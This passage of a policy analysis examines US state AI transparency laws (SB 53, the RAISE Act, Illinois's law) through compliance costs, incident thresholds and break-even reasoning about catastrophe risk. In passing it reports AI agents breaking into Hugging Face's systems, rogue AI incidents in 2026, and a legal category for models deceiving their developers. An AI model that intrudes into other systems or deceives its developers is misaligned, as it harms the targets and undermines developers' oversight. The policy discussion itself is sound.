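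The state fees each company pays could even rise. If two of the five companies left the market, the other three would each pay each state about $667,000 instead of $400,000. The number of incidents is harder to predict because it depends on how many people use AI, what they use it for, and how capable it is. A model that stops improving can still cause more accidents as more companies connect it to important systems.

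### What SB 53 has produced so far

It is hard to tell how much SB 53 has added to what companies already published. When it passed the law, the California Legislature found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice. The law's clearest addition is that a company can no longer abandon its published framework without consequences.

Incident reports are exempt from public records requests. In January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services is due to start publishing yearly summaries that don't name companies, and the Attorney General will do the same for whistleblower reports. Until then, outsiders have little basis for judging how well either system works.

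Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's hack. When AI agents break into another company's systems, as at Hugging Face, the break-in need not meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the definition's four categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires a model to deceive its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

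The July 2025 version of the bill might have covered the break-in, because it included loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property". Legislators narrowed the definition that September. Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote in October 2025 that the high threshold would reduce the burden on companies, but warned that it might leave governments with less information to prevent future harm. New York and Illinois use almost the same definition, so their 72-hour deadline wouldn't apply to a similar break-in in 2027.

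Advocates of stricter rules also criticise what companies publish. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, argues that companies' own risk reports consistently underestimate threats and leave out important information, including incidents in which AI systems went rogue. The complaint is plausible because California's law lets the company write the report, choose the tests and decide what to redact, and requires no outside check. But Moses is advocating more outside evaluation, and only a systematic comparison of the reports with later events could show how common the problem is.

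### A patchwork of state laws

A company that sells AI nationally may have to follow many different state laws. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an "emerging patchwork", and Anthropic said in its letter supporting SB 53 that federal rules would be better. Law firms, which earn fees from helping companies comply, don't all describe a patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), stresses that all three states use the same core template, and Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, expects New York's changes to make it easier to comply in several states.

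For now, the laws' shared template seems to matter more than their differences. A company can write one framework for all three states and meet their ordinary incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. All three require a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The main additional costs are the Illinois audit and two sets of registrations and fees. All three laws allow state officials to accept equivalent federal incident reporting in place of their own. The objection will become stronger if more states pass laws or these three amend theirs separately.

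### Sensitive information

The business groups feared that criminals or foreign governments could steal the risk summaries that companies send to the Office of Emergency Services. This concern is reasonable, because a summary of how a company's internal models might cause a catastrophe could help an attacker. SB 53 reduces the risk by limiting access to staff who need the information. Companies can also redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish if they explain the redactions and keep the originals for five years.

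The groups claimed that California's expert report on frontier AI warned against this level of disclosure, but the passage they quoted doesn't support that. It says that general information about risks can safely be public and that companies should take care before revealing specific vulnerabilities widely, which doesn't describe giving a confidential summary to one state office.

### Narrow laws and growing burdens

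Critics also fear that a light law will become heavier once it is in place. Legislators made SB 53 lighter before it passed. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030 and made reports on internal use confidential. New York's law also became lighter than first proposed. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original version allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones.

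The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues that SB 53 works because it is narrow. The cost evidence mostly supports this. The full requirements apply to few companies, those companies can use documents they already produce to comply, and the state doesn't tell them how to build their models.

California's expert report defended transparency for a different reason, as a way to gather evidence legislators can use when they decide on stricter rules. But a law narrow enough to cost very little may not produce much evidence, as the OpenAI hack showed. Lowering the threshold for reporting incidents would be a cheap improvement. At $250,000 per report, even four more a year would cost a developer $1 million, less than the assumed cost of the Illinois audit.

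Since SB 53 passed, the pressure has been towards heavier rules. Illinois adopted the audits that California had dropped. Moses describes two further California laws, one creating a voluntary system of state-approved auditors and the other a register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither requires developers to undergo an audit. On 18 September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory outside verification, auditors inside companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. Two months later, Newsom released the next steps towards mandatory safety standards.

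The critics were therefore right that the burden could grow, and a company that budgeted only for SB 53 would probably set aside too little. But LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) links the governor's order to alarm about rogue AI incidents, so the growth in California was not simply regulatory drift. The article also reports that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

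## Does a slowdown make transparency rules cheaper or unnecessary?

Supporters of transparency rules sometimes describe them as insurance that gets cheaper if AI progress slows. A sceptic can answer that the danger shrinks too, and that a lower premium is no reason to insure against something that probably won't happen. Both have a point, so the case for the rules in a slowdown depends on how far their cost falls relative to the danger.

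### The break-even probability

Let p be the chance of an AI catastrophe in a given year, L the loss it would cause, r the share of that loss the rule prevents on average, and C the rule's yearly cost to companies and the state. The rule is worth having if

p × r × L > C

The rule therefore breaks even at p = C/(rL). Suppose, for illustration, that it costs $50 million a year and prevents 1% of a $100 billion loss, or $1 billion. The break-even probability is then 5% a year.

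| | Chance of catastrophe | Expected saving | Cost | Net value per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 10% | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Slowdown, same cost | 4% | $40 million | $50 million | −$10 million |
| Slowdown, lower cost | 4% | $40 million | $20 million | $20 million |

If a slowdown cuts the danger to 4% and the cost stays the same, the rule no longer pays for itself. If the cost also falls to $20 million, the break-even probability drops to 2% and the rule still pays for itself, but it is no better a bargain than before the slowdown. Because the cost and the danger have each fallen by 60%, the rule still saves two dollars for every dollar spent, and its net value has dropped from $50 million to $20 million.

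A slowdown makes transparency laws better value only if it reduces the cost of compliance by a larger percentage than it reduces the danger. Under the staffing assumptions used earlier, complying with the three state laws costs 45% less in a slow year. The laws would therefore be better value in a mild slowdown that made a catastrophe 20% less likely, but worse value, though possibly still worth having, in one that made it 60% less likely.

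The result also depends on losses being very large. SB 53's definition of a catastrophe begins at $1 billion in damage, and preventing 1% of a loss that size saves about $10 million. A rule that cost $50 million a year would cost more than it saved, even if such a loss happened every year.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can put a well-founded number on p. Car insurers have records of past accidents, and poker players can calculate their odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI catastrophes have neither, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to distrust any claim that p is 4% rather than 10%. The break-even formula doesn't require such precision, because it only gives how likely a catastrophe must be for the rule to be worthwhile. A reader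 can judge that 5% a year is far too high without a precise estimate. But the formula does need a value for r, which nobody has measured either.

### Information instead of compensation

Fire insurance pays for a new house whether or not anyone noticed the smoke. A transparency rule pays nothing after a loss, and helps beforehand only if somebody learns of a danger and does something about it. In that respect it is more like a smoke alarm. The share of the loss it prevents is roughly the product of three numbers:

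- the chance that a disclosure reveals the danger
- the chance that someone then acts in time
- the share of the loss that their action prevents

If these are 20%, 25% and 20%, r is 1%, as in the example. If no official reads the reports and no journalist or researcher follows them up, r is zero no matter how candid the companies are.

The speed of progress mainly affects officials' chance of acting in time. Suppose slower progress doubles that chance to 50% by giving them more time. The rule then prevents 2% of the loss. At a 4% chance of catastrophe, it saves an expected $80 million a year, which exceeds even the original cost of $50 million. The extra time is a better argument for transparency rules when progress is slow than the fall in compliance costs.

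Rapid progress could also weaken the case for the rule by leaving officials less time to act. If they had only a 10% chance of acting in time, the rule would prevent 0.4% of the loss. At a 10% chance of catastrophe, it would save $40 million a year and cost $50 million. A transparency rule could therefore cost more than it saves when the danger is greatest, unless the law also gives officials the staff and powers to respond quickly.

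### How far AI moves while a law is pending

The formula covers only two options, having a rule and not having one, but legislators can also wait and pass the rule later if the danger grows. The risk of waiting depends on the legislative lag, which is the time from a decision to seek a law until its duties take effect.

SB 53's duties began in January 2026, about 15 months after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and asked for *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act by mid-June 2025, and its duties begin in January 2027, more than 18 months later, not counting the time legislators spent writing and debating the bill. California's first public summaries of incident reports are also due in January 2027, about 27 months after the veto.

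The table shows how much the length of tasks AI can complete would grow during each of these periods. The first two doubling times are the rates compared earlier with METR's measurements, and the third is for a slowdown to half the long-run pace.

| Lag | 4-month doubling | 7-month doubling | 14-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 months (SB 53) | 13-fold | 4.4-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 18 months (RAISE Act, from passage) | 23-fold | 6-fold | 2.4-fold |
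| 27 months (SB 53's first public summaries) | 108-fold | 14-fold | 3.8-fold |

If legislators want a law in force before AI can complete 100-hour tasks, and the lag is 18 months, they have to start when AI can complete tasks of about 4.4 hours at the fastest rate, 17 hours at the middle rate and 41 hours at the slowest. In November 2025, METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4.9 hours. By then, legislators would already have been late at the fastest rate, but they could have waited about another year at the middle rate and about three and a half years at the slowest.

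That is a strong point for the sceptic, who can make it without denying that AI could eventually cause a catastrophe. If progress has slowed, waiting is fairly safe, and legislators who wait will know more about the danger when they write the law. Economists reach a similar result about climate policy. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a fast-approaching tipping point favour early action.

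### Waiting without knowing the pace

Legislators have to choose a policy before they know which column of the table describes their situation. Even a large slowdown can take most of a year to show up in the measurements, and nobody can be sure it will last. Forecasts have also been unsteady. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* cites a graph of predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus, where the average expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years. The essay concludes that most people should stop choosing between short and long timelines. For a legislator, this means choosing a policy that does tolerably well under both.

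Suppose that if AI is progressing steadily, the yearly chance of catastrophe is 10% and a transparency rule costs $50 million. In a deep slowdown, the chance falls to 1% and the rule costs $20 million.

- If legislators act and AI has slowed, the rule costs $20 million a year and saves $10 million, a net loss of $10 million.
- If they wait and AI has not slowed, they forgo a net gain of $50 million a year.

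If both mistakes take equally long to correct, acting is the better choice whenever the chance of steady progress is above one in six. If the rule still cost $50 million in the slowdown, the net loss would be $40 million a year and the chance would have to exceed 44%. Because the cost falls, someone who is fairly confident of a slowdown, but not certain, can still support the rule.

Waiting to pass a law also differs from waiting to use a technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) uses an economic model to distinguish learning by doing, in which people scale a technology up and see what happens, from learning by waiting, in which understanding improves with time while the scale stays fixed. Learning by doing can lock in a dangerous technology, while learning by waiting delays the technology's benefits. Postponing a disclosure law does not hold AI at a fixed scale, because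 companies keep building and selling larger systems, and the legislature learns less from what they are doing. Disclosure rules let officials learn more while leaving companies free to scale up.

How much more they would learn is unclear. SB 53 does not make companies publish capability scores or training compute, so its disclosures alone would not have shown whether GPT-5 marked a slowdown. Its confidential summaries of the risks from internal use are more promising, because the public record is least reliable about unreleased models. Casper and colleagues list 15 regulatory goals that would produce evidence, including registration of frontier models and reports on a developer's computing resources, which would be more useful for tracking the pace of AI. By their count, the United States fully met only one of the 15 goals in February 2025, which was to have a government institute for AI.

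Another argument against waiting depends little on the pace of AI. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, the law professor Peter Salib (2025) criticised writers who feared AI disasters but opposed every bill as imperfect. He thinks most proposed AI laws are badly written, so the likely alternative to a decent bill is a worse one or none. A slowdown weakens his warning that four years is an eternity in AI, but it is no reason to expect better drafting later. Salib also predicted that other states might copy a good first law, and Illinois largely did so.

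### A trial before a commitment

Economists describe the right to make a decision later as a real option. When an investment is irreversible and its returns are uncertain, keeping the option open has value, so a company should often wait even if the investment looks profitable. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies this idea to companies deciding whether to adopt AI and adds a third choice, a small pilot. The pilot costs something, but the company learns things it would not learn by waiting and can still abandon the project.

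A transparency rule resembles the pilot, and licensing or mandatory safety standards resemble the full commitment. This is only an analogy, because the model concerns a company's profits. Still, *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites three conditions that a choice must meet to count as a true option, and they are a useful test.

The first condition is a credible right to act later. States may lose this right, because Congress can override state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip out a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing them, but a December 2025 executive order revived the aim. The second is a limit on how much the holder can lose, which SB 53 mostly meets, since it covers few companies and caps their penalties. The third is a real decision at the end of the pilot, because a pilot that nobody evaluates only adds costs. California reviews the law's definitions every year, but nothing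 obliges legislators to decide by a certain date whether the disclosures justify stricter or lighter rules.

### Radical optionality

Two legal scholars at LawAI have set out in full the case for "radical optionality", which means preparing to regulate without yet doing so. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, rest it on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI will arrive within ten years. By this they mean AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
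2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring, or how best to handle them.
3. A technology with so much power and so many military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments will take years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

They conclude that governments should gather information, hire experts, protect whistleblowers, evaluate models and help companies secure them. They expect this to cost taxpayers money but to place only a negligible burden on AI companies. They cite a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, under which about five companies would each have had to email the government once every few months.

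The argument depends mostly on the first assumption, which Winter and Bullock leave others to defend. But the assumption is weaker than a forecast, so someone who thought after GPT-5 that transformative AI had become unlikely, but was still possible within ten years, could accept it. Anyone confident of a lasting plateau would have to reject it, and Winter and Bullock agree that their policies "would mostly be redundant" in that case. Their argument therefore supports the claim that the case for transparency rules survives a slowdown until it becomes clear that transformative AI is not coming soon, but not the stronger claim that a slowdown makes those rules more worthwhile.

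Their argument about money is less careful. They would let governments spend an almost unlimited amount, because even a 5% chance of helping with such an important transition would justify the cost. If the stakes are high enough, this reasoning can justify nearly anything, including the strict rules they oppose. They avoid that conclusion by treating lost innovation as the only downside that matters, so their argument depends on whether the burdens on companies stay as small as they expect.

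The fourth assumption also means the lag in the table is too short. Once a law is in force, officials still have to set up secure ways to share the reports and recruit people who can understand them. Winter and Bullock think state governments generally lack the capacity to handle detailed confidential information about frontier models, and would rather have the federal government collect it. If they are right, California's Office of Emergency Services may receive a useful warning and be unable to act on it.

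### Transparency for people who expect slow change

Some people who doubt that AI will quickly transform society still support transparency. In *AI as Normal Technology*, conference slides based on his work with Kapoor, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call transparency "unconditionally helpful" for reducing risk. They list transparency requirements, reporting of harmful incidents and whistleblower protection among the "no regret" policies, which will help however AI develops. They prefer such policies to ones that depend on a particular forecast, because they don't expect experts to agree about AI risk.

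They repeated the point in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, describing transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as common ground between people who see AI as a normal technology and people who don't. They also complain that the federal government has done little about any of these. In *Regulating AI Development*, the physicist Steven Koonin (2026) says he thinks no country can control the global development of AI, but he would still require American laboratories to document their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents and to give a government body confidential access.

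This agreement is good evidence that people can support transparency without believing in rapid progress. It is weaker evidence for the laws states have passed, because the supporters want to learn about different things. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, discrimination, job losses, surveillance and the concentration of power are far more important than catastrophes, which are the subject of SB 53's safety frameworks and incident reports.

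The formula can take account of this with one more term. Let b be the yearly value of what a rule reveals about ordinary harms. The rule is then worth having if

p × r × L + b > C

In a permanent slowdown, p may be close to zero, and then the rule is worth having only if b exceeds C. That seems doubtful for SB 53 because it defines reportable incidents so narrowly. A law that also required developers to report smaller accidents would cost more, but it would keep much of its value even if the catastrophe never happened. People who defend transparency as worthwhile at any speed of progress have a good reason to want such a law.

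### Rules that outlast their purpose

The calculation about acting and waiting assumed that legislators could repeal a mistaken law as quickly as they could pass a missing one. Repeal is usually slower. If it took four times as long, acting would be the better choice only if the chance of steady progress were above 44%, rather than about 17%. If the cost also failed to fall in a slowdown, that threshold would rise to 76%.

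Winter and Bullock themselves warn that regulation tends to be hard to change once adopted and that governments are bad at predicting technology. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost immediately. They think SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold would have become obsolete too, because within months DeepSeek had built a leading reasoning model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost under $6 million. They would let an agency define frontier models, though they admit that legislators probably put the cost threshold in the bill to reassure start-ups.

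*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* draws the opposite conclusion from persistence. It argues that early choices shape a technology for a long time, so policymakers should establish good habits of disclosure and risk assessment while the industry is young. Secrecy can indeed become a lasting habit, just as a bad rule can persist, but the argument supports acting early only if the early rule is a good one.

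An expiry date would answer much of the objection. A transparency law could lapse after five years unless legislators renewed it, which would force them to review what it had revealed. But it might lapse during a slowdown, just before progress picked up. Legislators could reduce that risk by letting the reporting duties expire but keeping the staff who know how to use the reports.

### From light rules to heavier ones

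A sceptic may accept SB 53 as it stands but oppose it as a first step towards heavier rules. Suppose the light rule costs $50 million a year, as before, and has a 30% chance of growing into one that costs $250 million. The expected cost is then $110 million a year. The break-even probability would rise from 5% to 11% if the heavier rule prevented no more harm than the light one, but would stay at 5% if it prevented five times as much. So the chance of growth counts against the light rule only to the extent that the heavier rule would prevent less harm per dollar.

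Casper and colleagues accept the slippery-slope objection's premise that regulation can creep, but argue that disclosure leads to stricter rules only if people see the evidence and decide to act on it. They think it would be very odd to protect a democratic society from information about the products it uses. Their argument is persuasive when evidence drives the change, but less so when a single alarming incident drives it, or when an agency can add reporting duties without a new law, as New York's can.

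Some supporters intend the rules to grow. Once reporting requirements are in place, Winter and Bullock write, "the next step is to establish an auditing regime". They also consider the objection that regulators with more capacity will find more things to regulate. They answer that elected politicians should supervise the regulators, and that powers to gather information are hard to abuse. They grant that onerous reporting rules could still harm innovation.

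Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar complaint about heavier measures such as licensing and restrictions on publishing models. They expect these measures to escalate as capabilities spread, and ask supporters to say in advance where they would stop. It would be fair to ask the same of people who support transparency. A sceptic could more easily accept a disclosure law if its supporters had said which findings would justify audits and which would justify repeal.

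### Backlash against false alarms

Early action can also make later action harder. This argument comes from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who was leading its policy work, and he made it five months before the launch of GPT-5. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 405*, divided policies by how they would look if powerful AI took longer than expected. He called some "no regret" actions, such as building up independent testing, monitoring AI's effects on the economy and improving laboratories' security. Others were "regretful" if the timing was wrong, and he gave three examples:

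- security so strict that it makes life in a laboratory very unpleasant, which companies might later abandon as too onerous
- mandatory testing by outsiders before a model's release, which adds friction and could provoke the kind of opposition that SB 1047 met
- loud warnings about particular misuses, which could make the people giving them look like Chicken Little and leave policymakers less receptive to later warnings

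In context, Clark was asking whether the no-regret actions would be enough if powerful AI arrived by 2027, and he answered "almost certainly not". He described a dilemma but did not say how to resolve it, though some readers took this as an executive's argument against regulation.

Disclosure rules are not among his three examples. They don't delay a release or make daily laboratory work much harder, so companies have less reason to rebel. The warnings that people use to get such rules passed are more vulnerable to a slowdown. If advocates tell legislators that a catastrophe is two years away and AI then stalls, those legislators may distrust the next warning. The reaction of White House officials to GPT-5 shows how quickly opponents can use a disappointing model against the people who gave the warnings. Advocates can avoid most of this by arguing from uncertainty. The argument "We don't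 know how fast this is moving, and companies should tell us what they find" remains reasonable whether AI speeds up or stalls.

The backlash argument also has a limit, because legislators can avoid every false alarm only by waiting until they are sure of a danger, which makes them late to act on the real ones. Whether to act sooner depends on how much harm a false alarm would do, and requiring a handful of very large companies to publish information would do little.

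### False reassurance

A weak rule can do harm if people believe it is strong. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) studied rules that make companies disclose information about their training data, which supporters often compare to nutrition labels. It found that the rules suggest several protections that the required disclosures don't provide. People can easily make the same mistake about safety frameworks. A voter who hears that California regulates catastrophic AI risk may wrongly assume that an official checks whether a model is safe before its release.

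Koonin sees this danger even in the documentation rules he recommends. He notes that requirements that sound simple in a statute can become bureaucratic labyrinths or, at worst, "compliance theater". He warns more sharply that schemes claiming to control AI development worldwide can create an illusion of safety. As a remedy, he wants legislators to say openly what a rule can't achieve.

The reassurance that a transparency law provides does little harm if AI is progressing slowly, because delaying stronger rules then matters little. If progress is fast, that reassurance could be the law's most harmful effect. Suppose the law prevents 1% of the expected loss but leads legislators to postpone a stricter law that would have prevented 10%. During the delay, people are worse off than if the transparency law had never passed.

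There is no clear evidence on whether weak laws delay strong ones. Weak laws might satisfy the demand for action, or they might make further regulation seem normal. Psychologists have found only mixed evidence that people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one. California has moved towards stricter rules since SB 53, which is some evidence against complacency there, but alarming incidents in 2026 would probably have pushed legislators in that direction anyway.
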